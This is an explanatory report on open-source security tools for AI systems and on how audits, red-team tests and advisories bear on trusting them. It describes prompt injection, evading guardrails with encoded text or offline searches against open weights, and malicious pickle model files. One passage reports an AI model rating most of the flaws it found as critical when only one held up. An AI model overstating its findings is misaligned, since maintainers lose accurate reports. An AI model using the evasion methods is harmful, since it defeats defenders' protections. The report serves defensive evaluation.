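# Open-source security tools for AI systems: what red-team tests, audits and other evidence show about whether to trust them

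## What the tools do and how their makers invite scrutiny

Open-source security tools for AI systems are programs with public source code that protect applications built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Some check every request and block text that looks like an attack. Others inspect a model file before it loads, or attack an application to show its owner where it breaks. NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft publish such tools. Very small teams also publish them, and often ask the public to contribute code, attack the tool and audit it.

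The tools exist because language models have a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can sometimes get it to follow a sentence planted in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. Red Hat, which sells Linux and AI platforms to businesses, considers the problem intrinsic to language models. In its view, nobody can patch it like an ordinary flaw, and developers should treat a model's output as untrusted until something has checked it.

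Safety middleware checks what passes between an application and a model, or between an agent (a model that can act through tools such as email or a database) and its tools. According to the draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) from AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for testing security software, such a product may inspect user prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, writes to an agent's memory or messages between agents. It may run at any level from a library inside the agent to the operating system underneath.

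### The main types of tool

A guardrail is a filter that allows or blocks prompts, outputs or actions. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is one of the best known. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe it as a proxy between the user and the model. The developer writes rules, or "rails", in Colang, a small language, but the filter also relies largely on prompting a language model. When a message comes in, the program uses a language model to restate it as a short standard phrase, looks for a rule that matches the phrase, and takes the next step from that rule. If no rule matches, the language model proposes the next step. Separate moderation rails prompt a language model to judge whether the user's message, and later the model's answer, is acceptable.

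Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit's moderation rails on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. With both rails on, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. Without the rails, it already blocked 93% of the harmful requests, so the rails added about six percentage points. That model is now long out of date. The researchers advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

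LlamaFirewall, Meta's guardrail system for agents, combines a small classifier that scores text for signs of injection with a language model that checks the agent's reasoning for departures from what the user asked. Other guardrails are little more than a trained model. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of four models with between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the fast mode, the model reads the text once, and small add-on classifiers, grouped by kind of threat, return verdicts in 45 to 57 milliseconds. The developers report F1 scores above 94% on three test sets they chose themselves. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that set off an alarm), so a user cannot tell from it whether to expect more false alarms or more missed attacks.

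A gateway is a program through which an application sends all its calls to AI models. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, accepts requests in a single format, translates them for each model provider, and tracks spending. It usually also holds the secret keys to the accounts with those providers. Newer gateways sit between an agent and its tools. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs, and control which tools the agent may use.

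Model file scanners address an older problem. Developers first shared the weights of open models as Python "pickle" files, which, as Red Hat points out, can execute commands when loaded. This is possible because a pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding data, and an instruction can call any function on the machine. The open-source scanner picklescan reads the instructions without executing them and flags calls to functions on its list of dangerous ones. Most new models come in a safer format, safetensors, which stores the weights without any instructions.

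Red-team tools test AI systems but don't protect them. NVIDIA's garak sends a model many prepared attacks and checks its answers for signs that any succeeded. Microsoft's PyRIT gives testers components for building longer attacks, in which one model may write the hostile messages and another may grade the replies.

### One request through a protected application

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that can read order records and issue refunds. Before any customer uses it, an engineer downloads an open model to serve as a classifier, and picklescan checks the file for malicious instructions. If it misses one, loading the model runs the attacker's code with the same access as the engineer's machine, which often includes passwords to the shop's cloud account.

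A customer then writes that a parcel never came, and attaches a letter. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five points at which NeMo Guardrails can act. Input rails check the message before the model receives it. Retrieval rails check documents that the application fetches, and dialog rails keep the conversation on paths the shop has defined. Execution rails cover the model's calls to tools and what the tools return, and output rails check the reply before the customer sees it. To do this, the guardrail has to read everything in plain text, including the customer's address, letter and order history. It may also run the shop's own Python code, since developers write execution rails as Python functions.

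The message passes the input rail and goes to LiteLLM, which attaches the shop's secret key and forwards the request to the company that runs the model. If the moderation rail also uses a hosted model, it has already sent the customer's words through LiteLLM as part of its own prompt, so an attacker can write a message aimed at both the moderation model and the assistant. LiteLLM handles every prompt and reply for the applications behind it. An attacker who controls it can spend the shop's money with all its model suppliers.

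The model responds with a tool call to refund the order. An execution rail checks the amount, and an MCP gateway passes the call to the order system with credentials that can move money. The model then writes its reply, and the output rail clears it.

Protection also depends on how the shop has connected the parts. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents a packaged version of the service with two addresses. One passes a message through the input rails, the model and the output rails, then returns the finished answer. The other returns only a verdict, so the guardrail blocks nothing unless the shop's own code acts on it.

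A flaw in a protective tool can do more damage than a flaw in the assistant it protects. The assistant has access to its own conversations and perhaps one refund function, while the gateway may hold the whole company's keys. Red-team tools are not in the request path, but a tester's copy of garak or PyRIT typically has keys to the system under test and a record of the attacks that worked.

### What openness permits, and what a project publishes

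The usual licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 (which covers NeMo Guardrails), let anyone read the code, run it, change it and publish the changed copy without asking the maker. Both researchers and attackers can therefore look for flaws and test the tool on a private machine as often as they like.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes a tool that screens what an AI agent writes to its long-term memory and reads back from it. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, hosts the project. The detection rules are public, which helps attackers evade some checks but not others. For values that must never change, the tool stores a SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and any alteration produces a mismatch even if the attacker has read the rules. Its patterns for leaked passwords and keys are easier to evade, because an attacker who knows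 them can split a secret into pieces or encode it so that no pattern matches. The developers plan an interface that lets teams add their own detectors and keep them private.

Reading a guardrail's files reveals less when the guardrail is itself a model. Anyone can download and run SingGuard-NSFA, but nobody can tell by reading its billions of weights which attacks will get through, so the main benefit of openness is that people can test it.

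A project that invites scrutiny usually publishes a few documents beside the code. The licence grants the rights just described, and a contribution guide explains how strangers can submit changes. A security policy, by custom in a file named SECURITY.md, gives a private address for reporting flaws, so that the makers can repair them before attackers learn of them. NVIDIA's *Security Policy* for another project in the NeMo family is typical. NVIDIA asks reporters to use a web form or another private contact instead of opening a public issue. It asks that emailed reports include the affected version, the type of flaw, steps to reproduce it, working exploit code and a description of the possible damage. Some projects add a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reported flaws. Others put out a call for auditors, often just a line in the project's description asking qualified people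 to review the code.

In 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that catalogues public code, recorded a licence, a contribution guide and a security policy for NeMo Guardrails. The record's fields for an audit and a threat model (a written statement of which attacks a program should withstand) were empty, though an audit report may exist elsewhere. The record counts 2,514 changes by 75 people, but it doesn't count how many people read the code looking for flaws.

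All of these documents are good evidence that the makers want to hear about flaws, but almost no evidence that anyone has looked for them. A completed review leaves other records: the names of the reviewers, the exact version they read, the time they spent, what they found and what the makers then fixed. If a project has a security policy and no reported flaws, its code may be excellent, or no competent outsider may ever have read it.

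Reports that do arrive may also go unanswered. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security* (2026) attributes the grants to an unprecedented number of security findings, many from automated systems, that maintainers lack the means to sort and fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said that grant money alone would not solve this. A two-person team that invites anyone to attack its guardrail can expect the same problem on a smaller scale.

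### Three claims inside "this tool is secure"

A user who trusts one of these tools relies on three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true. The code claim is that the tool's own code has no serious exploitable flaw. The detection claim is that the tool catches the attacks it is meant to catch, at a stated rate of false alarms. The release claim is that the package the user installs was built only from the reviewed source.

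Docker's MCP gateway shows that a security tool's own code can be unsafe. It runs an agent's tools in containers, which are sealed-off compartments of a computer. Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* warns of CVE-2026-55887, a high-severity flaw in versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1. An attacker could write the label on a container image (the packaged program) so that the gateway read part of it as start-up settings, and the attacker's code then ran on the host machine, outside the container. Version 0.42.2 fixes this. The flaw was unrelated to how well any filter recognises attacks, and it affected users who had installed the genuine package.

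The makers of Agent Memory Guard tested it on 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. It caught 37 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Two of the three misses were access keys that the tool should have recognised as secrets. Its pattern for GitHub keys expects exactly 36 characters after the prefix, and the key in the test had 37; a Google key was three characters too long for its pattern. Both are failures of detection, and neither involves tampering or gives an attacker a way into the tool. The makers chose fixed lengths to avoid false alarms on random strings, but this means detection gets worse whenever a provider lengthens its keys, even if the tool's code stays the same. The test was also small. With no false alarms in 15 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

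The release claim, that a package matches its published source, fails when someone tampers with the package on its way to the user. In 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public index from which Python programmers install software. Even a flawless audit of the source beforehand would not have helped, because the harmful code was only in the package.

The usual kinds of evidence bear on these claims unequally.

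| Kind of evidence | What it is | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Named outside experts review stated code over a stated time and write a report. | Code claim, for the version they read |
| Penetration test | Testers try to break into a running installation within agreed limits. | Code claim, together with the way the owner has set the tool up |
| Red-team test | People or programs act as attackers to make a system fail, for a guardrail usually by getting a forbidden prompt past it. | Detection claim |
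| Security advisory | A public notice describes a flaw in named versions, often with a CVE number from the common catalogue of vulnerabilities. | Code claim as a rule; release claim if the notice concerns a tampered package |
| Certificate | An auditor reports on an organisation's controls or gives it a seal, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. | None directly; some support for the release claim if the controls cover who may publish packages |
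| Provenance | A signed record states which source and which build process produced a package. | Release claim |

An advisory is harder to interpret than the table suggests. It shows that the code claim was false for certain versions, but also that someone examined the code, found the flaw and told the makers.

### The size of the field and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026 and counted 42 of them as open source. The directory's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counted 37 of 83, of which 21 were purely open and 16 combined an open edition with a commercial offer. The November figure very probably includes both kinds. One of the October tools carried the Elastic License, which restricts selling the software as a service and does not qualify as open source under most definitions. Part of the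 increase from 83 to 102 tools in four weeks must come from the directory adding tools that already existed. None of its six categories covers model file scanners like picklescan.

Openness also varies by type. In October, 79% of MCP gateways and scanners had an open edition, compared with 31% of guardrails and 8% of platforms that monitor running agents. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* counts five open guardrails among 17 in November. Two of the five are no longer active. The owners of LLM Guard archived it in July 2026, and nobody has pushed code to Vigil since January 2024. Anyone can still read the code of both, but their maintainers probably won't fix any flaws a researcher finds.

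Agent Security Index checks each entry against the vendor's site, its code repository or another public source. This confirms what the vendor offers and at what price, but a listing doesn't mean that anyone has tested the tool. The index describes its *AI Agent Runtime Security Platforms in 2026* as "not a ranking by test score", and the guardrails on the front page, including NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, are marked "Lab: pending".

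The largest organised effort to build such tools in public is the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and IBM. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. On 2 September, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* that the alliance had moved, and raised the problem of one member dominating an industry consortium.

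Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* aims for a shared defensive stack of models, tools and techniques that defenders can inspect and adapt. The stack is also meant to cover everything around the model, including the harness (the code that feeds a model its context and carries out its actions), identity and policy checks, and recovery after a failure. All of it should be "open, testable, and auditable". Those words describe tools that somebody could audit, and the alliance's public call for tools and research is the same kind of invitation as a project's security policy. Its first formal proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence, warn those affected and turn repeated failures into common safeguards.

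In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Justin Boitano of NVIDIA said that open development lets independent researchers review one another's solutions and find blind spots. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, was more sceptical. He asked how anyone validates code written by unpaid volunteers, and said he expects more projects to sign their code cryptographically. Signing would help with the release claim, but it would not show whether a competent person had read the code or whether the filter works.

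The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than obscurity, though it adds that "Openness alone does not guarantee trust." Its main recent example is the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which the defenders could analyse only because they had open models to work with. This is a good argument for being able to run a model without a supplier's restrictions. It is weak evidence that outsiders find the flaws in open security tools, because the defenders were using an open model, not reviewing one.

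## What openness, testing and auditing can show in theory

### Raymond's claim and the people it needs

The best-known argument for public source code comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. His more exact version is that, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly diagnose almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

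Raymond argued that people can look for bugs in parallel. Programmers who build a feature together have to coordinate, but a thousand users can each try to break a new release without talking to one another. They also use the program differently and know different tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. His evidence was the Linux kernel, which ran for months or years without a crash even though many people wrote it. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

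The claim rests on the unstated assumption that qualified people actually examine the code. Raymond thought projects attracted such people automatically, because contributors select themselves by caring enough to learn how the program works and produce a reasonable fix. That is plausible for crashes, which annoy users into action, but much less so for security flaws, which ordinary use rarely triggers. A company can run a gateway for years without noticing that a forged request would expose the gateway's keys.

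Slashdot's *Are All Bugs Shallow?* summarises an attack on this premise by Shawn Hernan, a program manager at Microsoft. He looked at two efforts to find flaws in open-source code, one of them backed by the US defence research agency DARPA, and concluded that most people outside a project's core team lack the necessary skills and that "the vast numbers of 'eyeballs' apparently do not exist." Hernan was not neutral, since Microsoft competed with open source, but the Heartbleed flaw later gave his view some support. Heartbleed remained for two years in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that received around $2,000 a year in donations at the time. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* estimates that the flaw affected about 18% of all HTTPS websites. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute Raymond's claim, which applies only when enough people examine the code, but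 very few people may do so even when a program has millions of users.

### Why openness helps both sides equally in an ideal world

Opponents of open source replied that attackers can read the code too. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He based his argument on reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as people test it and fix the faults they find.

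Suppose a program starts with N flaws. Random testing triggers each flaw at its own rate, r times per hour, and the developers fix a flaw as soon as it is triggered. The chance that a flaw survives t hours of testing is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A surviving flaw causes r failures per hour, so each original flaw adds an expected r × e^(−rt) to the failure rate after testing.

After 1,000 hours of testing, a flaw that shows up every ten hours is almost certainly gone. One that shows up once in a million hours is almost certainly still there, but it adds very little to the expected failure rate. Flaws that show up about once in 1,000 hours add the most. In general, after t hours of testing, a flaw that shows up at rate r contributes most when r = 1/t. Its contribution is then 1/(e × t), so all N flaws together can contribute at most N/(e × t). *A Conservative Theory for Long Term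 Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this bound. For a program with 100 initial flaws and 10,000 hours of testing, the bound is at most one failure every 272 hours on average.

Anderson used a related result from his work with Brady and Ball. In a large program, the failure rate is close to K/t, not just below such a bound, over a wide range of testing times t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Developers therefore have to double the total testing to halve the failure rate, and a program that should run 100,000 hours between failures needs at least about 100,000 hours of testing.

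Suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If λ is 5, then 1,000 hours of testing without the source achieve as much as 200 hours with it. The program ends up with five times the failure rate it would have had after 1,000 hours of testing with the source, as measured by someone who can read the code. But attackers can't read the code either, so they work at a fifth of the speed. The two effects cancel, so opening the source to both testers and attackers doesn't change how long an attacker needs to break in.

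The cancellation requires that defenders and attackers face the same handicap. A company that tests with the source in hand and ships a closed product keeps an advantage of λ. Anderson answered that a large commercial product soon has tens of thousands of outside testers without the source, whose combined effort outweighs the insiders' early work even if λ is 100. Few security tools for AI systems have that many testers. By the same formulas, opening the source of a small product helps defenders only if it multiplies the total amount of honest testing by more than λ (assuming the code is equally good to begin with). Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software, so a two-person team would need outsiders to contribute at least two to four times as much testing as the team does. For a guardrail that is itself a model, λ could be quite different, because an attacker who has the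 weights can compute which changes to a prompt lower the score the guardrail gives it.

### What breaks the symmetry

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) proves that open and closed programs are equally secure if they have many independent flaws, which people discover at random and fix at once. Anderson never claimed that this holds in practice, and the paper goes through the ways in which real software departs from these assumptions.

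Several of them favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K, and users of open programs may be better at reporting faults. Companies with closed products also have reasons to delay acting on bad news. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months to repair a flaw before publication, which the vendor spent arguing internally about which department was to blame. Anderson also compared Windows with Linux, each of which then had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by the K/t rule it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It wasn't, and he inferred that better code or more effective testing had made up the difference for Linux. This evidence is indirect and more than twenty years old.

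Other departures favour closed code, at least for a time. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it applies, while someone attacking a closed program must build test cases by trial and error. Source access also shows which code is new, and most flaws are in new code. Volunteers tend to fix what irritates them, so in Anderson's example they are unlikely to give Linux's smartcard drivers the attention that a hostile government could. He writes that a component's security depends on the scrutiny it "actually gets", not on what it "might get in theory".

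In the model, developers repair each flaw immediately, but Anderson reports that IBM at one time fixed mainframe bugs only when they were reported for the eighth time, and that most network attacks at the time used flaws for which a patch already existed. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw on any machine whose owner hasn't installed it. Flaws may also be related. The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs went about 20 years without a known break, mostly because of a lack of interest in finding one, until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many similar attacks followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

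Many rare flaws favour attackers, whether or not the source is open. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one flaw and can find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of finding the attacker's is about one in a thousand.

All of this applies to the code claim but only loosely to the detection claim, because the model depends on a repaired flaw staying repaired. When developers retrain a guardrail to block one family of attacks, its behaviour on other inputs can also change.

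### What a test without failures proves

Suppose testers send n attacks at a guardrail and none gets through. The true success rate p of such attacks may still be above zero. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to set a limit is to ask how large p could be before that result became surprising, meaning a chance of less than 5%:

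(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication in more than 30 patients. With smaller samples, it is safer to solve the equation exactly. For Agent Memory Guard's 15 harmless samples, 3/n gives 20%, while the exact answer is 18%.

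After 300 failed attacks, the success rate could still be about 1%. An attacker can usually try again, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Attacks in the test, all of which failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
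| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

To bring the figure for 100 tries below 5%, testers would need roughly 5,800 failed attacks.

The 63% is a cautious upper bound, not a forecast. It assumes the highest success rate that the test failed to rule out, and the real rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined, as they might be for a chain of filters. A person who began by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after 300 failed attacks, put the chance of a success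 in the next 100 at about 25%, rather than 63%. That starting assumption is arbitrary, and someone who knew that similar guardrails had all failed under attack should choose a more pessimistic one.

### Why the bound fails against attackers who adapt

The calculation works for surgical complications because the next patient resembles the previous ones, but an attacker has a strong incentive to send inputs that don't resemble those in the test.

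Suppose 290 of the 300 test attacks were in plain English and 10 were encoded, for example in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The guardrail stopped them all. For an attacker who sends only encoded text, the relevant sample is 10, and the success rate could be as high as 26%. If the attacker uses a trick that the test didn't include, the relevant sample is zero, and the success rate could be as high as 100%.

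Engineers have long known a milder version of this problem. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, discusses protection systems that face different mixes of demands in testing and in service. Ideally, tests include each kind of demand in proportion to how often it occurs in use. When they don't, the paper shows how to recalculate the bound on the probability of failure. But this requires some idea of what the mix will be in use, and attackers choose the mix that a guardrail faces, often after studying it.

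Attack attempts are not independent, either. An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts can be much more likely to succeed than the first. But repeating a failed prompt exactly won't help against a filter that always classifies the same text the same way. Once a prompt gets through, the attacker can reuse it against every installation with the same filter and settings.

An attacker can search for ways past an open guardrail on their own machine, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. A method that succeeds on average once in 100,000 independent tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in a million. Testing with a fixed list of attacks therefore shows only how well the guardrail detects attacks like those on the list. To learn how well it resists someone who studies it, testers have to adapt their attacks to it, and even then the result depends on how skilled they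 were and how long they tried.

### What two audits say about the flaws that both missed

A single audit report lists the flaws the auditors found but gives no way to estimate how many they missed. Two independent audits of the same code make an estimate possible, through a method biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many fish in the second batch are marked, the pond probably holds few others. Similarly, if the second auditors find many of the same flaws as the first, the two teams together have probably missed few.

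If one team of auditors finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the second team caught 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also caught 40% of all the flaws in the code, its 8 findings are 40% of the total, which is therefore 20. This method, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (10 × 8 / 4 = 20). The teams found 14 different flaws between them (10 + 8 − 4), so about 6 remain unfound.

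This estimate is unstable when the counts are small, and with no overlap it requires dividing by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) prefer Chapman's correction in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In the example, 11 × 9 / 5 − 1 gives about 19 flaws, of which 5 are unseen. The standard error is about 4, so even if every assumption holds, the true number of unseen flaws could easily be 1 or 10.

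The assumption most likely to fail is that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect in simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects each, running each set-up 1,000 times. Chapman's method typically estimated 29 defects when all were easy to find and the two inspectors had the same average ability, but only 13 when 20 of the 30 were very hard to find. In the second case, each inspector found five or six defects on average, and they had about two in common, nearly all of them easy. When all 30 were hard, the simple formula gave no answer in 924 of the 1,000 runs because the inspectors had found nothing in common, and Chapman's estimate was typically 85% too low.

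The teams also have to work independently. Two firms that run the same scanning program or train their staff on the same checklist will find and miss many of the same flaws, and so will a second team that has read the first team's report. This overlap again makes the estimate too low. If the teams divide the work, with one examining the login code and the other the cryptography, they will share few findings however good they are, and the formula will overestimate how many flaws remain. The two teams must also have read the same version of the code, and someone has to correctly match findings that describe the same flaw.

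In studies with real documents, the estimates were usually too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found the largest underestimates with fewer than four inspectors, and its peer-reviewed version concludes that no model is accurate enough with so few. *Evaluating the effect of the number of naturally occurring faults* (2009), which used software requirements documents, also found generally low estimates, but they improved as the number of faults grew. Neither result comes from a security audit. Audits often produce few serious findings, and the worst flaws may be the hardest to see, so there is little reason to expect the estimates to be more accurate there.

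The method is still useful for deciding whether to inspect the code again. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's estimate led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. If two teams with the same scope find mostly different flaws, the code very probably contains many more. Finding mostly the same flaws is weaker evidence that few remain, because both teams may have found the easy ones.

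### How to read "no issues found"

If both teams report nothing, Chapman's formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 flaws, as it would if neither team had opened the files. The value of a clean report depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a flaw if one was there.

Suppose a tool is equally likely to have five serious flaws or none. A skilled team with plenty of time might have a 50% chance of catching each flaw. It would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so a clean report would lower the probability that the tool is flawed from 50% to about 3%. A hurried reviewer with a 5% chance of catching each flaw would miss all five 77% of the time, so a clean report would lower the probability only to about 44%, even if it were word for word the same as the skilled team's. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a harsher judgement that some schemes for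 awarding seals of approval are so poorly run that a buyer would get better security by picking a product at random than by choosing an approved one.

How much a clean report shows depends on the reviewers' effort, scope and skill. Effort means the number of days they spent, relative to the amount of code, or the number of attacks they tried. Scope means the exact version and the parts they examined. If they left out the component that stores the keys, the report is no evidence that the component is safe. The same goes for the finished package if they read only the source. Skill is the hardest to judge from outside, though it helps to know who the reviewers were, what they have found in similar code, and whether they had a reason to want the tool to fail. Anderson argues that hostile testers are much more effective, and that evaluators paid by the vendor are often nowhere near as good as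 the people who attack a system after its release.

For a guardrail, the reader also needs to know where the attacks came from and whether the testers could change them after seeing what it blocked. "No bypass found in 300 attempts" could mean that someone spent an afternoon running a downloaded list of old prompts, or that specialists with several weeks to study the model's weights tried 300 different strategies. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the bypass rate in both cases, but that limit doesn't cover attacks the testers didn't think of.

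## Published code audits of AI software

Auditors usually state which code they read and how long they had, so outsiders can judge the effort behind a result. In 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits reported that two of its consultants had spent a week on the code of safetensors, the file format that replaced pickle for most new models. The format's owners cited the result when they made safetensors their default. A later review covered 25 AI projects, with only four hours of code reading for each.

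### Who orders and pays for an audit

In 2013 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security engineer Kenneth White asked the public to pay for an audit of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program with anonymous developers. Two firms reviewed it in stages and reported in 2014 and 2015. They found flaws but no deliberate back door. The developers had abandoned the program before the final report came out, so the people who had copied its code into new programs had to make the repairs.

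Audits of AI software more often have institutional backing. Hugging Face, which wrote the safetensors library, commissioned its audit together with the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security work, paid for the review of 25 projects. The security firm Ada Logics carried out that review with support from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits for open-source projects.

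Trail of Bits has also written about auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's framework for building web interfaces to AI models. *SafeTensors* (2023), a page in the firm's catalogue of its work, lists a September 2026 audit of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with an agreement on its scope, including the kinds of attack the auditors will consider. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) gives the scope of the safetensors audit as the core library, written in the programming language Rust, and the Python code that lets other programs use it. The auditors asked whether an attacker could use the library to run code or cause a crash, and whether it checked its input well enough. They also asked whether the library's own tests included hostile files, and whether the format's description was precise enough for every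 program to read a file in the same way. In all of these questions, the attacker writes a malicious model file and gets someone to load it.

Maintainers can help auditors choose which code to review. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a page of praise for a later programme, one maintainer welcomed an opening conversation about past reviews and the parts of the code that had received less attention. Without that conversation, a second team may spend its time on code the first team already covered.

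The auditors then choose one version to review, because the code of an active project can change every day. For safetensors, they reviewed a single commit, which is a saved state of the code identified by a long string of letters and digits. Anyone can still download the exact code they read.

The two consultants worked from 20 to 24 March 2023, which the firm counts as two person-weeks. They read the code by hand, concentrating on how the library checks data and handles memory. They also ran static analysis tools, which search source code for suspicious patterns without executing it. For some of these tools they wrote their own rules, for example to find places where an error would crash the program. They used two more tools to check the software that safetensors depends on against lists of known flaws.

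Other tests run the code. In property testing, the tester writes a rule that should always hold, and a program tries to break it with random inputs. The auditors' rule was that saving data and loading it again should return the same data, and one of their tests checked this on 100 random examples per run. To make the tests pass, the auditors had to assume things the format's description didn't state, such as that no entry points to data outside the file.

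Fuzzing is a rougher method that suits programs that read untrusted files. A fuzzer takes an input, changes parts of it at random, feeds it to the program and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also record which lines of code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new ones, which helps them test rarely used code. Safetensors already had fuzzers, and the auditors extended some of their Python tests in the same way. Fuzzing can run for months without supervision, but it mostly finds crashes and similar visible failures. It can miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a gateway giving a secret key to the wrong user.

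Trail of Bits rates the severity of each finding, meaning the possible damage, separately from the difficulty of the attack. A high-severity flaw could affect many users and have serious legal or financial consequences, while an informational finding poses no immediate risk. Low severity includes risks that the client hasn't indicated are important, so a rating partly reflects the client's priorities. Difficulty is low if the type of flaw is well known and attackers can use or write a tool to exploit it, and high if they first need privileged access or other weaknesses.

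Severity is hard to judge from the source code alone. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) covers 27 flaws that an Anthropic model found and rated. The model rated eight critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scorers and the maintainers assessed them. In one case, the attacker would have needed an internal credential. Human reporters exaggerate too. OpenClaw counted 109 reports marked critical, and its maintainers had closed 95 of them as invalid.

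The auditors deliver a draft report, the software's owners fix what they can, and the auditors check the fixes. Trail of Bits presented its draft on 27 March, reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and delivered the final report on 3 May. In a fix review, the auditors look only at the changes made in response to their findings, so they could miss a new flaw that a fix introduced elsewhere in the system.

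Whether an audit is published often depends on the client. Trail of Bits, for example, made its safetensors report public at EleutherAI's request. Clients may prefer to keep reports they dislike private, so published audits are probably more favorable than audits in general.

### What the auditors found in safetensors

According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face created the safetensors format because anyone can upload a model to its site, including a malicious pickle file. The company said the best it could do about the pickle files already there was to flag suspicious-looking ones.

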